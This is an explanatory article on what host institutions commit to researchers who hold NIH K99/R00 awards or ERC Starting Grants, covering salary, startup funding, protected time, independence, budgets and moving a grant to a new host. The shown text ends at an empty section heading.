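# What host institutions promise newly independent researchers, and whether AI alignment can match it

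## What does a host institution promise a newly independent researcher?

Many research funders run grants for scientists who are about to lead their own work for the first time. Two of the best known are the Pathway to Independence Award of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), usually called the K99/R00, and the Starting Grant of the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. Both grants pay for research, but the researcher's job, laboratory and legal power to hire people come from the university or institute where they work, which funders call the host institution.

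A K99/R00 grant from the NIH funds a postdoc (someone with a doctorate who works for a few years in an established scientist's group) in two stages. The K99 supports up to two more years under a mentor, and the R00 then pays up to $249,000 a year for up to three years of her own research. The R00 can be worth nearly $750,000, but she cannot collect it as a private person. A university must make her a full-time assistant professor before the K99 runs out, or NIH normally keeps the money. She also needs the university to give her lab space, order her microscope, and let her supervise a doctoral student. The grant can cover a technician's wages, but the university has to employ the technician.

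All this follows from who legally holds the grant. NIH's *Wait…It's Not MY Grant?* explains that the agency makes most awards to institutions because federal rules on administration, costs and audits treat an organisation as the recipient. The organisation then names a principal investigator (PI), who has the authority and responsibility to direct the project. The PI need not be an employee, according to the grants policy section *Recipient Staff*. But an organisation that does not employ its PI must have a formal written agreement with her, and NIH then judges whether the arrangement will let the organisation meet its duties under the grant.

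Europe works in much the same way. Under its 2027 work programme, the ERC (2026) awards each grant to a host institution, which it defines as the legal entity that hosts the PI and is responsible for giving her the support she needs. The host can be a university, a research institute or a company. It normally employs the PI, though the ERC will consider exceptions, for instance if she is self-employed.

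A tenure-track post is a faculty appointment that the university reviews after some years and then either makes permanent or ends. A startup package is the money and resources a university gives a new faculty member to build a group before outside grants arrive. Protected time is the share of a researcher's working time that the host guarantees for research, free of teaching, clinics and committees. Indirect costs are the part of a grant that pays the host for expenses shared across projects, such as buildings, electricity and the accounts office.

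Researchers can't spend the full amount of a grant, because part of it covers the host's indirect costs. The ERC adds a flat 25% to most direct costs, so a full Starting Grant of €1.5 million includes roughly €1.2 million for the project and €300,000 for the host. The $249,000 a year from an NIH R00 also includes indirect costs, charged at the host's own rate. At a rate of 50%, for example, the researcher would have about $166,000 a year to spend.

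### The seven parts of a host commitment

The host's promises, to the researcher or to the funder, cover seven things: appointment and salary, start-up funding, space and facilities, protected time, authority, administration, and freedom to leave with the grant. No funder uses this exact list, which combines what NIH, the ERC and some smaller schemes each ask for.

The host's first promise is a job, because its other promises depend on it. For an R00, the host must appoint the researcher as a tenure-track assistant professor or the equivalent. The R00 budget can include salary, but NIH requires the university to offer the same salary package it would give a new hire without a grant, so the university remains responsible for her ordinary pay. An ERC host must engage the PI for the whole project and ensure she has proper sick and parental leave, insurance and pension rights, which can matter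 a good deal to someone who has relied on a series of fellowships.

The host pays for a new researcher's start-up package from its own funds. A package might consist of a microscope, two years of a technician's wages and money for chemicals. The National Library of Medicine (NLM), part of NIH, asks the R00 host to list what is in the package and to make it match what the host offers hires who have no prospect of an R00.

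Human Technopole, a life-sciences institute in Milan that has funded early-career researchers at other institutions, makes the most specific request about space. In its template for hosts, *Letter of Intent from Host Institution* (2020), it asks them to describe shared and dedicated laboratory space, including square metres, bench space and the number of cages for animal work. Hosts could much more easily promise "access to appropriate facilities", but that would be much harder to enforce. The host pays for the building and recovers some of the money through indirect costs.

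Some funders set a minimum for protected research time. An R00 host must guarantee that the researcher can spend at least 75% of her full-time effort, or nine months in twelve, on research, whether or not the R00 funds that research. An ERC Starting Grant holder must spend at least 50% of her working time on the ERC project itself. The researcher's colleagues in the department teach the courses that she does not. This burden appears in no budget, which is perhaps why the promise is easy to neglect.

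Authority means the right to run the work. Under the ERC's model letter for hosts, scientific independence covers using the budget to meet the scientific aims, publishing as senior author (the person who led the work, usually listed last in laboratory science), choosing and supervising the team, and applying for further money independently. Granting this authority costs the host almost nothing in cash, though it may reduce the control of the senior professor who would otherwise have made those decisions.

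Without administrative support, a PI spends her protected time on administrative work. The ERC letter commits the host to help with managing the team, reporting and logistics, and to give the PI clear financial information on time. Indirect costs are supposed to pay for this. Human Technopole was stricter about price and capped the host's administrative charge at 10% of the grant money meant for consumables and equipment.

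Portability, the freedom to leave with the grant, is the only promise that takes effect when the relationship ends. An ERC host must let the PI move the grant to a new institution if she asks, provided the project can still reach its aims. Human Technopole's fellows could change host without penalty after reasonable notice, and the new host had to offer terms at least similar to the old ones. The old host loses whatever is left of the grant. This probably helps to make hosts keep the other six promises, since a PI who can take her money elsewhere has leverage with her dean.

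### Telling whether someone is independent

Job titles are a poor guide to what an institution has promised a researcher. Universities have research scientists, instructors, fellows and several kinds of assistant professor, and the same title can mean leading a group at one university and working in someone else's laboratory at another. NIH's K99 award is only for researchers who are not yet independent, so NIH gives applicants a set of signs of independence to look for, rather than relying on titles.

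| | Signs of independence | Signs of non-independence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | She received a startup package for her own research | Another investigator's grants fund all of her research |
| Space | She has research space dedicated to her own work | She works entirely in space assigned to another investigator |
| People | She may hire technicians or postdocs and be the responsible supervisor of graduate students | Institutional policy bars her from hiring them or from being the responsible supervisor |
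| Grants | She may apply for NIH research grants as PI | Institutional policy bars her from applying as PI |
| Standing | She has a full-time faculty post and may attend faculty meetings | She lacks other faculty rights, such as attending those meetings |

NIH warns that having one or more of these signs does not settle whether a researcher is independent. They are still a useful practical test, because four of the five rows don't depend on a title. Someone whose university calls her an assistant research professor, but who lives on her supervisor's grants, works in his lab and may not apply for money herself, fails nearly all of them. A scientist at an institute with no professors could meet the tests for money, space, people and grants. NIH also looks beyond titles in difficult cases. A doctor with a faculty post may still qualify for the K99 if the post makes her independent in treating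 patients but not in research, while someone who has held an independent research post in industry does not qualify, even if she was never a professor.

An R00 host must supply most of what a K99 applicant must not already have. The table therefore summarizes what changes when a postdoc becomes a PI.

The table leaves out day-to-day control over time and money, and how long the position lasts. The NIH Common Fund, which runs a separate award for scientists who skip the postdoc stage, covers the first in its definition of an independent research position. Under that definition, the principal investigator controls the award's budget and the project's space and resources, may apply for other grants, and has no significant teaching or administrative load from the host. Because the table doesn't cover duration, a researcher on a two-year contract could meet every criterion in it and still be out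 of work in the third year.

### Why funders want the promise in writing

NIH doesn't give a reason for each of its conditions, so the reasons are partly inferred. But it is not hard to work out what a host might do without these conditions.

Under the no-offset rule, a host institution may not use R00 funds to replace its usual startup package or salary. Without this rule, a department that had set aside $500,000 for a new hire could let an R00 holder start on the NIH money alone and spend the $500,000 on something else. NIH intends the award to add to what a new professor has, but much of it would in effect go to the department.

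It might also keep the researcher where she was. A senior professor benefits from having a good postdoc who brings her own funding, so her "independent" project can become a branch of his without anyone acting in bad faith. NIH therefore wants the K99 mentor to state which parts of the research the candidate can take with her, and it asks any recipient who stays at the same institution for a plan to separate from the mentor. Human Technopole went further and required the host to sign an agreement not to influence the PI's judgement about her research in any way.

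A university might let a newly independent researcher go when her money ends, since someone who arrives with three years of funding is a cheap hire only for those three years. An R00 host must confirm that the job does not depend on the award coming with her, and the NLM asks how long the appointment lasts and when the tenure review falls. The ERC's condition is weaker because the host need only engage the PI for the length of the project. *Letter of Intent from Host Institution* falls somewhere between the two. It had the host promise to do its best for the researcher's career and declare whether she would be eligible for its academic posts.

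These promises need to be in writing because the researcher is in a bad position to enforce them herself. The grant agreement is between the funder and the host. Her bargaining power peaks just before she accepts the offer and drops sharply once she has turned down the other offers and moved. A letter on file with the funder lets somebody with money at stake compare what she was promised with what she got. Human Technopole stated that it could revoke the funding and demand all of it back if the real terms differed from the letter and the host gave no justification. If the promised facilities were late, the host had to cover research costs and salaries until they were ready. The ERC treats the host's support letter as binding and as confirmation of the PI's independence, while NIH staff can review the startup package before they release the R00.

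NIH (2026) announced in August that it will merge the K99 with a related award, the K22, under the code KT1/R00 for applications due on or after 12 October 2027. Reviewers will still score institutional commitment, according to a companion explanation from NIH (2026), though the agency has not finished writing the detailed instructions.

### What the host gets in return

In return for signing all this, the host receives the indirect costs and a new colleague whom outside reviewers have already vetted at no expense to the hiring committee. The New York Academy of Sciences' *Grantsmanship for Postdocs* advises postdocs that a K99/R00 holder's selling points on the job market are that she brings her own money and has already come through a very competitive review.

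The host's larger return comes later, if the PI does well and wins full-sized grants such as the R01, NIH's standard research project grant, each of which pays the host indirect costs at its full rate. NIH asks the R00 host to explain how it will help her apply for an R01, which would benefit them both. The host's name also goes on her papers, and Human Technopole had the host acknowledge in writing that the fellow would list both affiliations.

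NIH's *Early Independence Award (DP5)* describes an award for scientists who skip the postdoc. Its stated aims include encouraging institutions to build independent career tracks for recent graduates, and so demonstrating gains in the institution's research capability as well as the candidate's productivity. The award pays up to $350,000 a year in direct costs for up to five years. An institution may put forward only two candidates for each call, so universities run an internal contest before applying to NIH. Stony Brook University, on its *NIH Directors Early Independence Award* page for the 2026 round, asks for a letter in which the department chair confirms that the candidate will have an independent position, explains how and why the university chose this person, and describes the resources it will provide.

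## What must a US university commit before NIH pays the R00?

NIH's institutes and centres each fund research in their own field, and the one that awards a K99 also decides whether to release the R00. All follow common rules, and some add stricter ones. Under *Career Transition Awards*, a chapter of NIH's grants policy, a K99 holder is not guaranteed the R00.

The scientists who review a K99 application can't assess the R00 host, because the applicant does not yet know who will hire her. She itemises the K99 budget but enters only a yearly total for the R00. The reviewers judge her, her plans, her mentor and the institution where she will spend the K99. NIH staff look at the new employer later, without sending the application back to outside reviewers. At the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, staff then concentrate on the host's commitment and research environment,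 according to the institute's *Transition to the Independent (R00) Phase*.

### From the K99 to the R00

NIH strongly encourages a K99 holder to contact her program official, the staff member who oversees her grant, as soon as she plans to apply for independent jobs and no later than six months before the K99 ends. NINDS would like to hear from her before her first interview. A department chair can change a draft offer fairly easily, but finding another $100,000 may be hard once a dean has signed. NIH therefore suggests that she or the university discuss the package with the official before it is final.

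A promotion during this period could also put her award at risk. Under NIH's *NCI Pathway to Independence Award*, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) turns away K99 applicants who already have the title of assistant professor or research assistant professor, and anyone who becomes independent before the K99 award loses both phases. In NIH's *Individual Career Development Funding Considerations and Contacts*, which lists each institute's terms, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute urges both applicants and K99 holders to check before they take any title other than postdoctoral fellow.

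A K99 holder has until the end of the K99 to accept a tenure-track offer. The host institution has no duty to hire her, and according to the National Library of Medicine's *FAQ Pages*, most of the library's K99 holders move elsewhere for the R00.

The K99 normally lasts at most two years, and a postdoc's chance of getting the R00 can depend on how much longer her institute will wait for a host. Under the NIH grants policy she can request a no-cost extension, which gives her up to another year but no more money. If no host applies within that year, she loses the R00. NINDS rarely grants these extensions. It will wait while she negotiates an unsigned offer, or for the results of interviews that she had or arranged before the K99 ended, but not for anything she arranges later.

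The new university then applies for the R00 on her behalf, at least two months before the proposed start date. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism asks for the application 90 days before the K99 ends, according to NIH's page of institute terms. The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering considers applications that arrive by 30 June for funding by 30 September, when the federal financial year ends. Later applications may have to wait for the next year's budget.

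The application is short by NIH standards. It contains a detailed budget at the new university's rates, an updated research plan of under five pages, a description of the facilities, a report on the K99 and a final evaluation from the K99 mentor. The department chair adds a letter setting out the university's commitment. If the work involves animals or human subjects, NLM withholds the award until the relevant ethics committee gives final approval, according to its *Application Instructions for R00 Transition Applications*.

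NIH staff check that the application is complete, and they will not activate the R00 if they judge the host's commitment inadequate. If they refuse, the institute sends the researcher a written explanation, typically within 60 days of receiving the application. A university that files at the two-month deadline could therefore learn of a refusal at about the time it expected the money, after the researcher has accepted the job and perhaps moved house.

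If NIH approves, it issues a notice of award that names the new university and the amount. Approval also depends on NIH having the funds, which the university cannot control. Institutes treat leftover K99 money differently. NINDS does not let the researcher carry it into the R00, while NLM typically subtracts it from the next year's R00 payment if the researcher leaves the K99 early.

### What the chair has to promise

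The chair's letter contains most of the host commitment. NLM requires the signature of someone who can bind the institution, usually the dean or department chair. It also wants the university to describe what it would commit without the R00.

The researcher must accept the university's job offer before NIH decides whether to pay the R00, so the university has to hire her while the grant could still fall through. NIH forbids the university from making the job conditional on the grant, because she would then lose both if NIH refused. NLM also forbids making her continued salary or the rights of full faculty status conditional on it, so a university can't, for example, offer an assistant professorship that reverts to a staff scientist post if the money doesn't come.

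The 75% minimum for research time (50% for surgeons) applies at least as long as the R00 lasts. In guidance on a related set of awards for clinicians, NINDS (2019) counts half a day a week as 10% of full-time effort. At that rate, the remaining 25% is a day and a quarter a week for teaching, committees, patients and anything else the department wants from her. One lecture course, with its preparation and marking, could take most of that time.

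A chair could sign such a promise without considering who will teach the courses. NLM asks the university to describe how it will free her time, for instance by cutting her teaching load or committee work, and how it will cover that work, for instance by hiring or reassigning staff. This is one of the few places where a funder makes the host address the extra work for her colleagues.

NLM requires the university to describe how it will provide an office, a laboratory, equipment and, if the research needs it, access to patients or other study populations. NIH sets no minimum size for the space and asks for less detail than Human Technopole did.

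Lastly, NIH expects an R00 holder to win an R01 before the R00 runs out, with the host's help. NINDS asks for a strong mentorship plan that covers both competitive grant applications and her wider career. This is the least firm of the commitments, because no university can promise that she will win, and a chair could probably satisfy it with a paragraph about senior colleagues reading drafts. It is still of some use to a new professor who would otherwise have to ask busy colleagues for a favour. She also keeps one advantage whatever the host does, since NLM confirms that R00 holders still count as new investigators when they apply for their first R01.

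### Startup money and the no-offset rule

The R00's $249,000 annual cap includes the university's indirect costs. Suppose a university has an indirect cost rate of 55% (the figures in this example and the next are illustrative). Dividing the cap by 1.55 leaves about $161,000 a year in direct costs, and the other $88,000 or so goes to the university. Over three years, the researcher controls about $482,000 of a $747,000 award.

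Her own pay may come out of that too. If her salary is $120,000 and she charges 30% of it to the R00, plus benefits worth 30% of that share, she uses about $47,000 a year. A postdoc at $85,000 including benefits leaves about $29,000 for reagents, animals, sequencing and travel. NCI allows R00 money to pay for postdocs, technicians and lab managers but not for secretaries or administrative assistants, according to an archived version of NCI's *K99/R00*, so the host has to provide office support.

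The researcher has less to spend at a university with a higher indirect cost rate. She would have about $192,000 a year at a 30% rate and about $146,000 at a 70% rate. The real difference is usually a little smaller, since universities don't charge indirect costs on some items, such as large equipment. The R00 pays for a small team, and the startup package pays for most of what the team needs to begin.

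The no-offset rule protects that package. A department that normally gives a new assistant professor $600,000 to start a laboratory cannot reduce that to $350,000 for a hire who will bring an R00.

| | Colleague hired without a grant | R00 holder, as the chair proposes | R00 holder, under the no-offset rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup package from the university | $600,000 | $350,000 | $600,000 |
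| R00 direct costs over three years | $0 | $482,000 | $482,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | $832,000 | $1,082,000 |

The chair can argue that even with the smaller package, the R00 holder would have $232,000 more than her colleague. NIH does not accept this argument, because the comparison covers only what the university gives each new hire and excludes the grant. The chair's plan would save the department $250,000, just over half of the R00's direct costs.

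The same reasoning applies to salary, but the line is harder to draw because the R00 budget may include some pay for the researcher. NLM allows this as long as the university still pays the share of base salary that it routinely pays new faculty. Many US universities pay professors for nine months and leave them to cover the summer from grants. An R00 holder at one of these could presumably charge her summer months to the grant, since the university would not have paid for them. But if the department normally pays for all twelve months and asks her to charge three of them to the R00, it is using the grant to replace its own money.

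NINDS lets the researcher draw at most 30% of her salary from the R00. If the host expects faculty to raise part of their salary from grants, as many medical schools do, it must provide an explicit plan for years four to six in case she fails to raise her share. Those are the years after the R00 ends, when a new professor without an R01 would be most vulnerable.

The rule's weak point is that NIH has to know what other new hires get. The university must send a detailed description of the R00 holder's package, but not its offer letters to colleagues. Packages also vary within a department, because someone who works with mice needs more than someone who analyses data, so a chair who wants to save money can choose a cheap package for comparison. Program officials who have seen many packages can probably spot a very low one, but they would find it much harder to notice that a $600,000 offer had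 become $520,000.

The researcher can find out more easily, by asking recent hires what they got. She can also make an unusual argument to the chair, that the university could lose the grant if the package is poor.

### Nonprofits and companies as R00 hosts

Organisations other than universities can also host an R00, including nonprofits with or without US charitable status, small businesses and larger companies. NIH judges any host outside higher education by the nature of the appointment and whether the researcher can conduct independent research and apply for an R01 or its equivalent. The host must also have suitable infrastructure and a history of external research funding, which NCI repeats in its answers to applicants.

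The R00 host must be a US organisation outside NIH's own laboratories. A postdoc may hold a K99 in those laboratories but forfeits the R00 by staying on there as an independent investigator, because NIH pays its in-house scientists from a separate budget.

Established nonprofit biomedical institutes, such as the Salk Institute in California and the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, should pass these tests without much trouble because they have their own faculty, laboratories and long records of NIH funding. A three-year-old nonprofit funded by one donor would find it harder. It might have no record of outside research grants, and perhaps no other new research leads whose startup packages NIH could use for comparison.

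A company would have to show that the researcher chooses her own questions and may apply for NIH grants as PI. Many company scientists can do neither, since their employer assigns their projects and can reassign them. Companies also rarely have a tenure track, so a company's case would depend on the phrase "or equivalent", which the notice doesn't define. NIH does seem to accept that companies can have equivalent jobs, because it bars from the K99 anyone who has held an independent faculty post "or its equivalent, in academia, industry or elsewhere". A K99 holder with a company offer should talk to NIH staff well before she accepts it, as the agency advises.

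NIH's guidance is not entirely consistent on whether for-profit organisations are eligible. In answers last reviewed in July 2025, NLM tells someone at a "dot.com company" that he can't apply for a K99 because only nonprofit, public or private institutions may do so. The current notice lists for-profit organisations as eligible for both phases. NLM's answer seems to reflect an earlier version of the rules, and the notice should take precedence.

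None of these NIH documents names a nonprofit or company that has hosted an R00. Hosting one is probably routine for research institutes with their own faculty. Companies are eligible on paper, but that is weak evidence that they host R00s in practice, and it is quite possible that NIH has rarely had to decide such a case.

### How often NIH refuses

NIH's guidance on the transition gives no count of refusals or of packages that universities improved after NIH objected. *Grants 360°*, a set of notes for applicants, states that the institutes fund most transition applications but don't guarantee funding. This is the nearest thing to an estimate, but the notes give no figures to support it, so it is weak evidence.

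A low refusal rate is plausible, though, because a university has little reason to file an application that a program official has already called inadequate. NINDS says that, in its experience, consultation before negotiations are well under way can help avoid delays and problems in activating the award. This suggests that some universities have made offers that NINDS would not accept. If a department chair adds $100,000 to a package after a call from NIH, the application is counted as an ordinary approval. A K99 holder who never finds a tenure-track job would not be counted as a refusal either, since no university applies for her R00. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that the conditions work well or that NIH seldom examines the packages closely, and the published guidance does not show which.

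NIH has the most leverage over the university before it activates the R00. Afterwards the university must send annual progress reports and comply with the general terms of NIH grants. The K99/R00 notice sets no specific penalty for a host that gives the researcher an extra course to teach in her second year. She may also not want to report her department chair, who will have a say in her tenure.

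### What changes with the KT award

NIH plans to replace the K99/R00 with the KT1/R00, which keeps the two phases, their lengths and the R00's name. NIH expects to publish the full terms on 13 July 2027, take the first applications by 12 October 2027 and start the first awards on 1 July 2028, according to its forecast *Mentored Career Transition Award (KT1/R00)* (2026).

Under the forecast, the main host condition stays the same: the second phase still requires an approved, independent, tenure-track or equivalent faculty position. Nonprofits and companies remain eligible. But the forecast is only a summary, and it omits equal startup packages, the 75% minimum and the requirement for a job that doesn't depend on the award. It also doesn't give a maximum award, so the $249,000 cap could change.

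When NIH announced the new awards in August 2026, it listed changes to the number of funding notices, the requirement for data management plans and the rules on clinical trials, but none to the conditions on R00 hosts. In its companion explanation, NIH also kept the limit of four years' postdoctoral experience. The present host conditions will therefore probably carry over, though NIH has not confirmed this. The promised scoring of institutional commitment offers little reassurance, because reviewers will presumably still score the mentored phase, before anyone knows who the R00 host will be.

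The KT will also replace the K22, which some institutes use to fund only the newly independent phase. NIH lets people apply for the K22 without belonging to an institution that could receive the grant. It has not yet said whether the KT will offer anything similar.

The current K99 rules will matter for some time after the change. A researcher who applies in February 2027 could start her K99 that December, move to the R00 at the end of 2029 and finish at the end of 2032, presumably under the rules in force when she applied.

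## What does a host sign up to under an ERC grant?

An ERC applicant needs a host before she applies. The host's signed letter of support goes in with her proposal, and the ERC may reject a proposal that lacks one. At NIH, by contrast, a K99 holder looks for her R00 host after she has won the award.

Most hosts that sign the letter never have to act on it. NCP ERC, the German contact point that advises applicants, puts recent success rates for the ERC's three main individual grants at between 9% and 15%. For the 2027 round, Starting Grant applications close on 14 October 2026, the last results are due in August 2027, and the ERC plans to sign the grants that December. A university can therefore make its promises fourteen months before it has to keep them. The ERC expects to award about 373 Starting Grants in this round, with a budget of €594 million. Researchers may now apply up to ten years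 after their doctorate, but can hold only one Starting Grant in their career.

### The letter, clause by clause

The ERC supplies the text of the letter, and according to NCP ERC, a host may not change it, even when a term conflicts with national law. This can exclude US universities that want to host one of the two to four PIs on a Synergy Grant, because they struggle to reconcile some of the terms on gender with current US law.

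The host first commits to having the principal investigator (PI) lead the project. She should spend at least half her working time on the project and at least half in the EU or an Associated Country (a non-EU country that has joined the EU's research programme by agreement). The ERC monitors this and can reduce, suspend or end the grant if she falls short, so a department that gives her too much teaching risks losing income.

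The host must engage her for the whole grant, normally five years. A three-year contract with a possible renewal would presumably not be enough. "Engage" is looser than "employ", so a hospital, for example, can remain her employer and lend her to the university that holds the grant.

The clause on scientific independence covers the budget, senior authorship, the choice of team and applications for further funding. A head of department can't move the salary of a grantee's postdoc to another group. The grantee invites as co-authors those who contributed substantially, which gives her grounds to refuse a laboratory head who expects his name on every paper. Her choice of team is subject to the host's usual management practices, including its pay scales and hiring procedures, which can slow her down considerably. Under the same clause, she prepares the scientific reports to the ERC and has access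 to appropriate space and facilities, though the ERC sets no minimum size for the space.

The host must also provide equipment, services and administrative help. For example, it must make sure that team members send their results to the PI, and it must give her access to the online system the ERC uses to manage grants. If anything is likely to affect the grant, such as a plan to close her department, the host must tell her at once in writing.

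Her leave, workplace safety, insurance and pension rights must be adequate, but the letter gives no figures for any of them. The host also promises to apply the European Charter for Researchers, a set of EU principles on open recruitment, working conditions and career development. This is the closest the letter comes to a promise about her future, but it is too general to entitle her to a particular job.

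The PI has the right to move the grant to another host. The host must also investigate any alleged breach of research integrity and report it to the agency that runs ERC grants, even if the allegation concerns the PI who brought in the money.

### From the letter to a contract

The letter binds the host to the funder, as does the grant agreement the host later signs with the European Research Council Executive Agency, which manages the money. The PI is not a party to either document.

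The researcher's own contract with the host is the supplementary agreement, which both must sign before the host signs the grant agreement. Hosts can use or replace the European Research Council's model, *HE ERC Supplementary Agreement* (2022), but it sets out the minimum rights and duties. The model turns the promises in the letter into obligations that the host owes her. If she has a separate employer, the employer signs too.

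The host and the PI may add terms, for instance on patents or confidentiality, but the grant agreement takes precedence and any term that contradicts it is void. A clause in which the PI gave up her right to move the grant, for example, would have no effect.

She must also supervise the work, write the scientific reports, keep to her time commitments, follow the host's usual management practices and respect its intellectual property. If she plans to move the grant, she must tell the host immediately, which makes it difficult to arrange a move in secret.

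### When a host breaks the agreement

If a university refuses to let a PI hire the postdoc she has chosen and gives the post to a colleague's former student, she can show the dean the supplementary agreement. In many cases that is probably enough, because the university's research office will not want trouble with a major funder.

If the host doesn't meet its obligations, the PI can alert the agency. Under the model grant agreement published by the European Commission (2026), the agency may suspend payments, suspend the whole grant or terminate it if the host seriously breaches its obligations. It must first notify the host and allow it 30 days to respond. These powers are strong, but using them can also hurt the PI, because the grant pays her team. The agency doesn't reimburse costs incurred during a grant's suspension, and it accepts no liability for any damage its actions cause to the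 host or to others.

She can also sue the host under the supplementary agreement in national courts, normally those of the host's country. The EU General Court hears disputes over the grant agreement itself, which are between the host and the agency. A lawsuit against her employer could easily outlast what remains of a five-year grant.

If a host breaks its contractual promises, the researcher's most practical remedy is to leave. NCP ERC lists such a breach as a possible reason for transferring a grant, along with an appointment at another institution.

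### What the letter leaves out

The host does not promise in the letter a permanent post or any job after the grant. A university can hire a PI for exactly sixty months and meet every clause. Unlike some other funders, the ERC does not require a lasting position.

The host doesn't have to offer a startup package either. It must provide space and services, but it need not give her any of its own money for research. Under ERC rules the grant can pay for startup costs, and an applicant may ask for extra money to cover them, whereas NIH would regard those costs as the university's responsibility.

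The host usually pays part of the PI's salary and gets teaching in return. According to NCP ERC, the grant can pay her only for the hours she works on the project, so if she spends half her time on it, the grant can cover half her salary. If she worked on nothing else, the grant could cover all of it, and the host would have almost no cost beyond her office and laboratory.

Hosts may offer more than the minimum. NCP ERC advises applicants to mention in the proposal if the host offers a full salary, special equipment or a contract that outlasts the project, because evaluators generally view such support favourably. But the quality of the host is not an evaluation criterion, so a weak offer doesn't formally count against the applicant, and the ERC leaves the size of the offer to bargaining between her and the university.

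When her grant ends, her main protection within the ERC system is another grant. She can apply for a Consolidator Grant of up to €2 million, provided her current project ends no more than two years after the application deadline. If she wins, a host must again engage her for the length of the project.

### Hosting a researcher who is not a professor

Many Starting Grant applicants have no faculty post, and universities have their own ways of accommodating them. The Institute of Physics at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, asks an existing professor to complete a letter supporting the applicant (*ERC Starting Grants 2025, Supporting Professor endorsement letter*, 2024). The professor ticks boxes to show who will provide the applicant's office, laboratory, equipment and secretarial help, and guarantees the applicant's scientific and financial independence. EPFL does not send this letter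 to the ERC.

A successful applicant becomes a Research and Teaching Associate. In 2024 the post paid CHF 148,559 a year, plus 20% in social charges, with a yearly rise of CHF 2,500. She may create a research group and decide how to spend the grant, but even on a €1.5 million project, a professor must co-supervise her doctoral students.

EPFL also limits researchers on fixed-term contracts to nine years. A postdoc who has already spent five years there on such contracts would presumably reach the limit before a five-year grant ended, so the host she knows best might be unable to take her.

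The researcher's independence under this arrangement depends partly on the supporting professor. The ERC letter gives her authority over the work, but she may have to do it in his laboratory. If they fall out, she has some protection from her contract, but he is the one with a permanent job.

Some universities choose among applicants long before the ERC does. In *ERC Starting Grants 2026* (2025), the social and political sciences faculty at the University of Lausanne (UNIL) set a deadline ten weeks before the ERC's for applicants to submit a project sketch, a CV and an estimate of the workspace, equipment and library access that the host institute would pay for itself. The institute decided within about three weeks, the dean's office then reviewed the files, and a vice-rector signed the letters. Applicants the institute turned down had seven weeks to find another host. This procedure makes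 the host consider its costs, which the ERC's standard letter does not.

### Where the €1.5 million goes

A Starting Grant pays up to €1.5 million over five years, with a proportionally lower maximum for shorter projects. The grant reimburses actual costs, so the ERC keeps any money the project doesn't spend. The flat 25% for indirect costs comes out of the €1.5 million.

| Item | Five-year cost |
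|---|---|
| Half of the PI's salary, at €90,000 a year | €225,000 |
| Two doctoral students for four years each, at €50,000 a year | €400,000 |
| One postdoc for four years, at €75,000 a year | €300,000 |
| Microscope (depreciation only) | €62,500 |
| Materials, travel, publishing and final audit | €212,500 |
| **Direct costs** | **€1,200,000** |
| Indirect costs for the host, at 25% | €300,000 |
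| **Total** | **€1,500,000** |

The microscope cost €100,000. The ERC normally pays only for the value an item loses during the project. The university writes off microscopes over eight years, so the ERC pays €62,500 for the five-year project. The university pays the other €37,500 but still has a working microscope at the end. In exceptional cases, the ERC can agree to pay the full price of an item a host buys specifically for the project.

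The 25% doesn't apply to subcontracting. If the PI paid an outside firm €100,000 for data collection, the other direct costs could come to €1,120,000 and the host would receive €280,000. A host therefore has a small financial incentive to keep work in-house.

The PI's salary can matter more than either rule. At EPFL's 2024 rates, half of a Research and Teaching Associate's pay and social charges would be about CHF 460,000 over five years. The franc and the euro are fairly close in value, so this is more than a third of the grant's direct costs.

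An applicant can also ask for up to €1 million in additional funding. UKRO's *Clarification on ERC Additional Funding*, from an office that advises UK institutions on European grants, confirms that she can do so even if she stays at the same institution. The maximum rises to €2 million for a PI who was working elsewhere at the application deadline and moves to the EU or an Associated Country to take up the grant. The applicant must justify the extra money, which reviewers assess with the rest of the budget. The ERC does not reduce the additional funding for shorter projects.

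A researcher who moves from Boston to Vienna could therefore win up to €3.5 million. If the flat rate applies to all of it, €2.8 million would go to the project and €700,000 to the host. That gives a European university a strong reason to sign the letter for someone it has never employed, and the ERC doesn't require it to add anything of its own.

### Changing host in year three

Suppose the PI in the budget example works in Lisbon and accepts a job in Vienna halfway through the grant. By then the project has spent €540,000 on direct costs, and Lisbon has earned €135,000 in indirect costs. The remaining €825,000 can move with her.

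| | What happens |
|---|---|
| Money already spent (€675,000) | Lisbon keeps it, including the €135,000 for indirect costs |
| Money not yet spent (€825,000) | Moves to Vienna, which can earn €165,000 of it as indirect costs |
| Microscope | Can move if Vienna pays Lisbon €68,750, the part that Lisbon has not yet written off |
| Laboratory and shared equipment | Stay in Lisbon |
| Patents and other rights in the results | Lisbon, Vienna and the PI agree a plan to transfer the rights |
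| Doctoral students and postdoc | Remain Lisbon's employees unless Vienna hires them |

Some of the unspent money may already be in Lisbon's account, because the ERC pays part of the grant in advance. If Lisbon has received €900,000 and the approved reports cover €675,000, it must pass the other €225,000 to Vienna if the agency asks. Vienna would claim the remaining €600,000 from the ERC as the work goes on.

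The right to transfer equipment covers only items that the host bought for the project and used for nothing else. The PI and the agency must both request the transfer, and national law can prevent it. A microscope that Lisbon shared with two other groups would stay where it was.

Moving the people is harder, because the model agreements have rules for money, equipment and intellectual property but none for staff. A doctoral student in her second year might have to choose between her supervisor and her university. At EPFL, supporting professors agree in advance to take over any students whom a departing PI leaves behind, and to find the extra money they may need to finish their theses.

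The PI first writes to Lisbon with a proposal for what will move and how, and a statement of the results so far. Lisbon then has to file the request with the agency, with a form in which Vienna accepts the obligations of the grant. If the agency does not answer within 45 days, the request counts as refused.

Lisbon may object only if national law makes the transfer impossible. It can't refuse on the grounds that it will lose money or that the department relies on her teaching. But she can't file the request herself, so a reluctant university could probably still delay her by some weeks if it is slow with the paperwork.

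Vienna must meet the ERC's conditions too, so she could not take the grant to a university in the US. A small group of grants can move only to another host in the same country. Some EU member states use their own allocations of EU money to award these grants to excellent proposals that the ERC can't afford to fund.

The right to leave helps even a PI who would rather stay. If her host in Lisbon wants to halve her laboratory space, she can point out that it would lose €825,000, a productive colleague and the chance to host her next grant if she left. A postdoc on someone else's grant cannot make a comparable threat.

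But her bargaining power falls as she spends the money. If she spends it evenly, she could take €1.2 million with her after one year, €600,000 after three and €300,000 after four. In the fifth year, when she most needs the university to offer her another contract, she has little left to take. A PI who wants a permanent post would therefore do well to ask for it in the first two years.

### How often grants move

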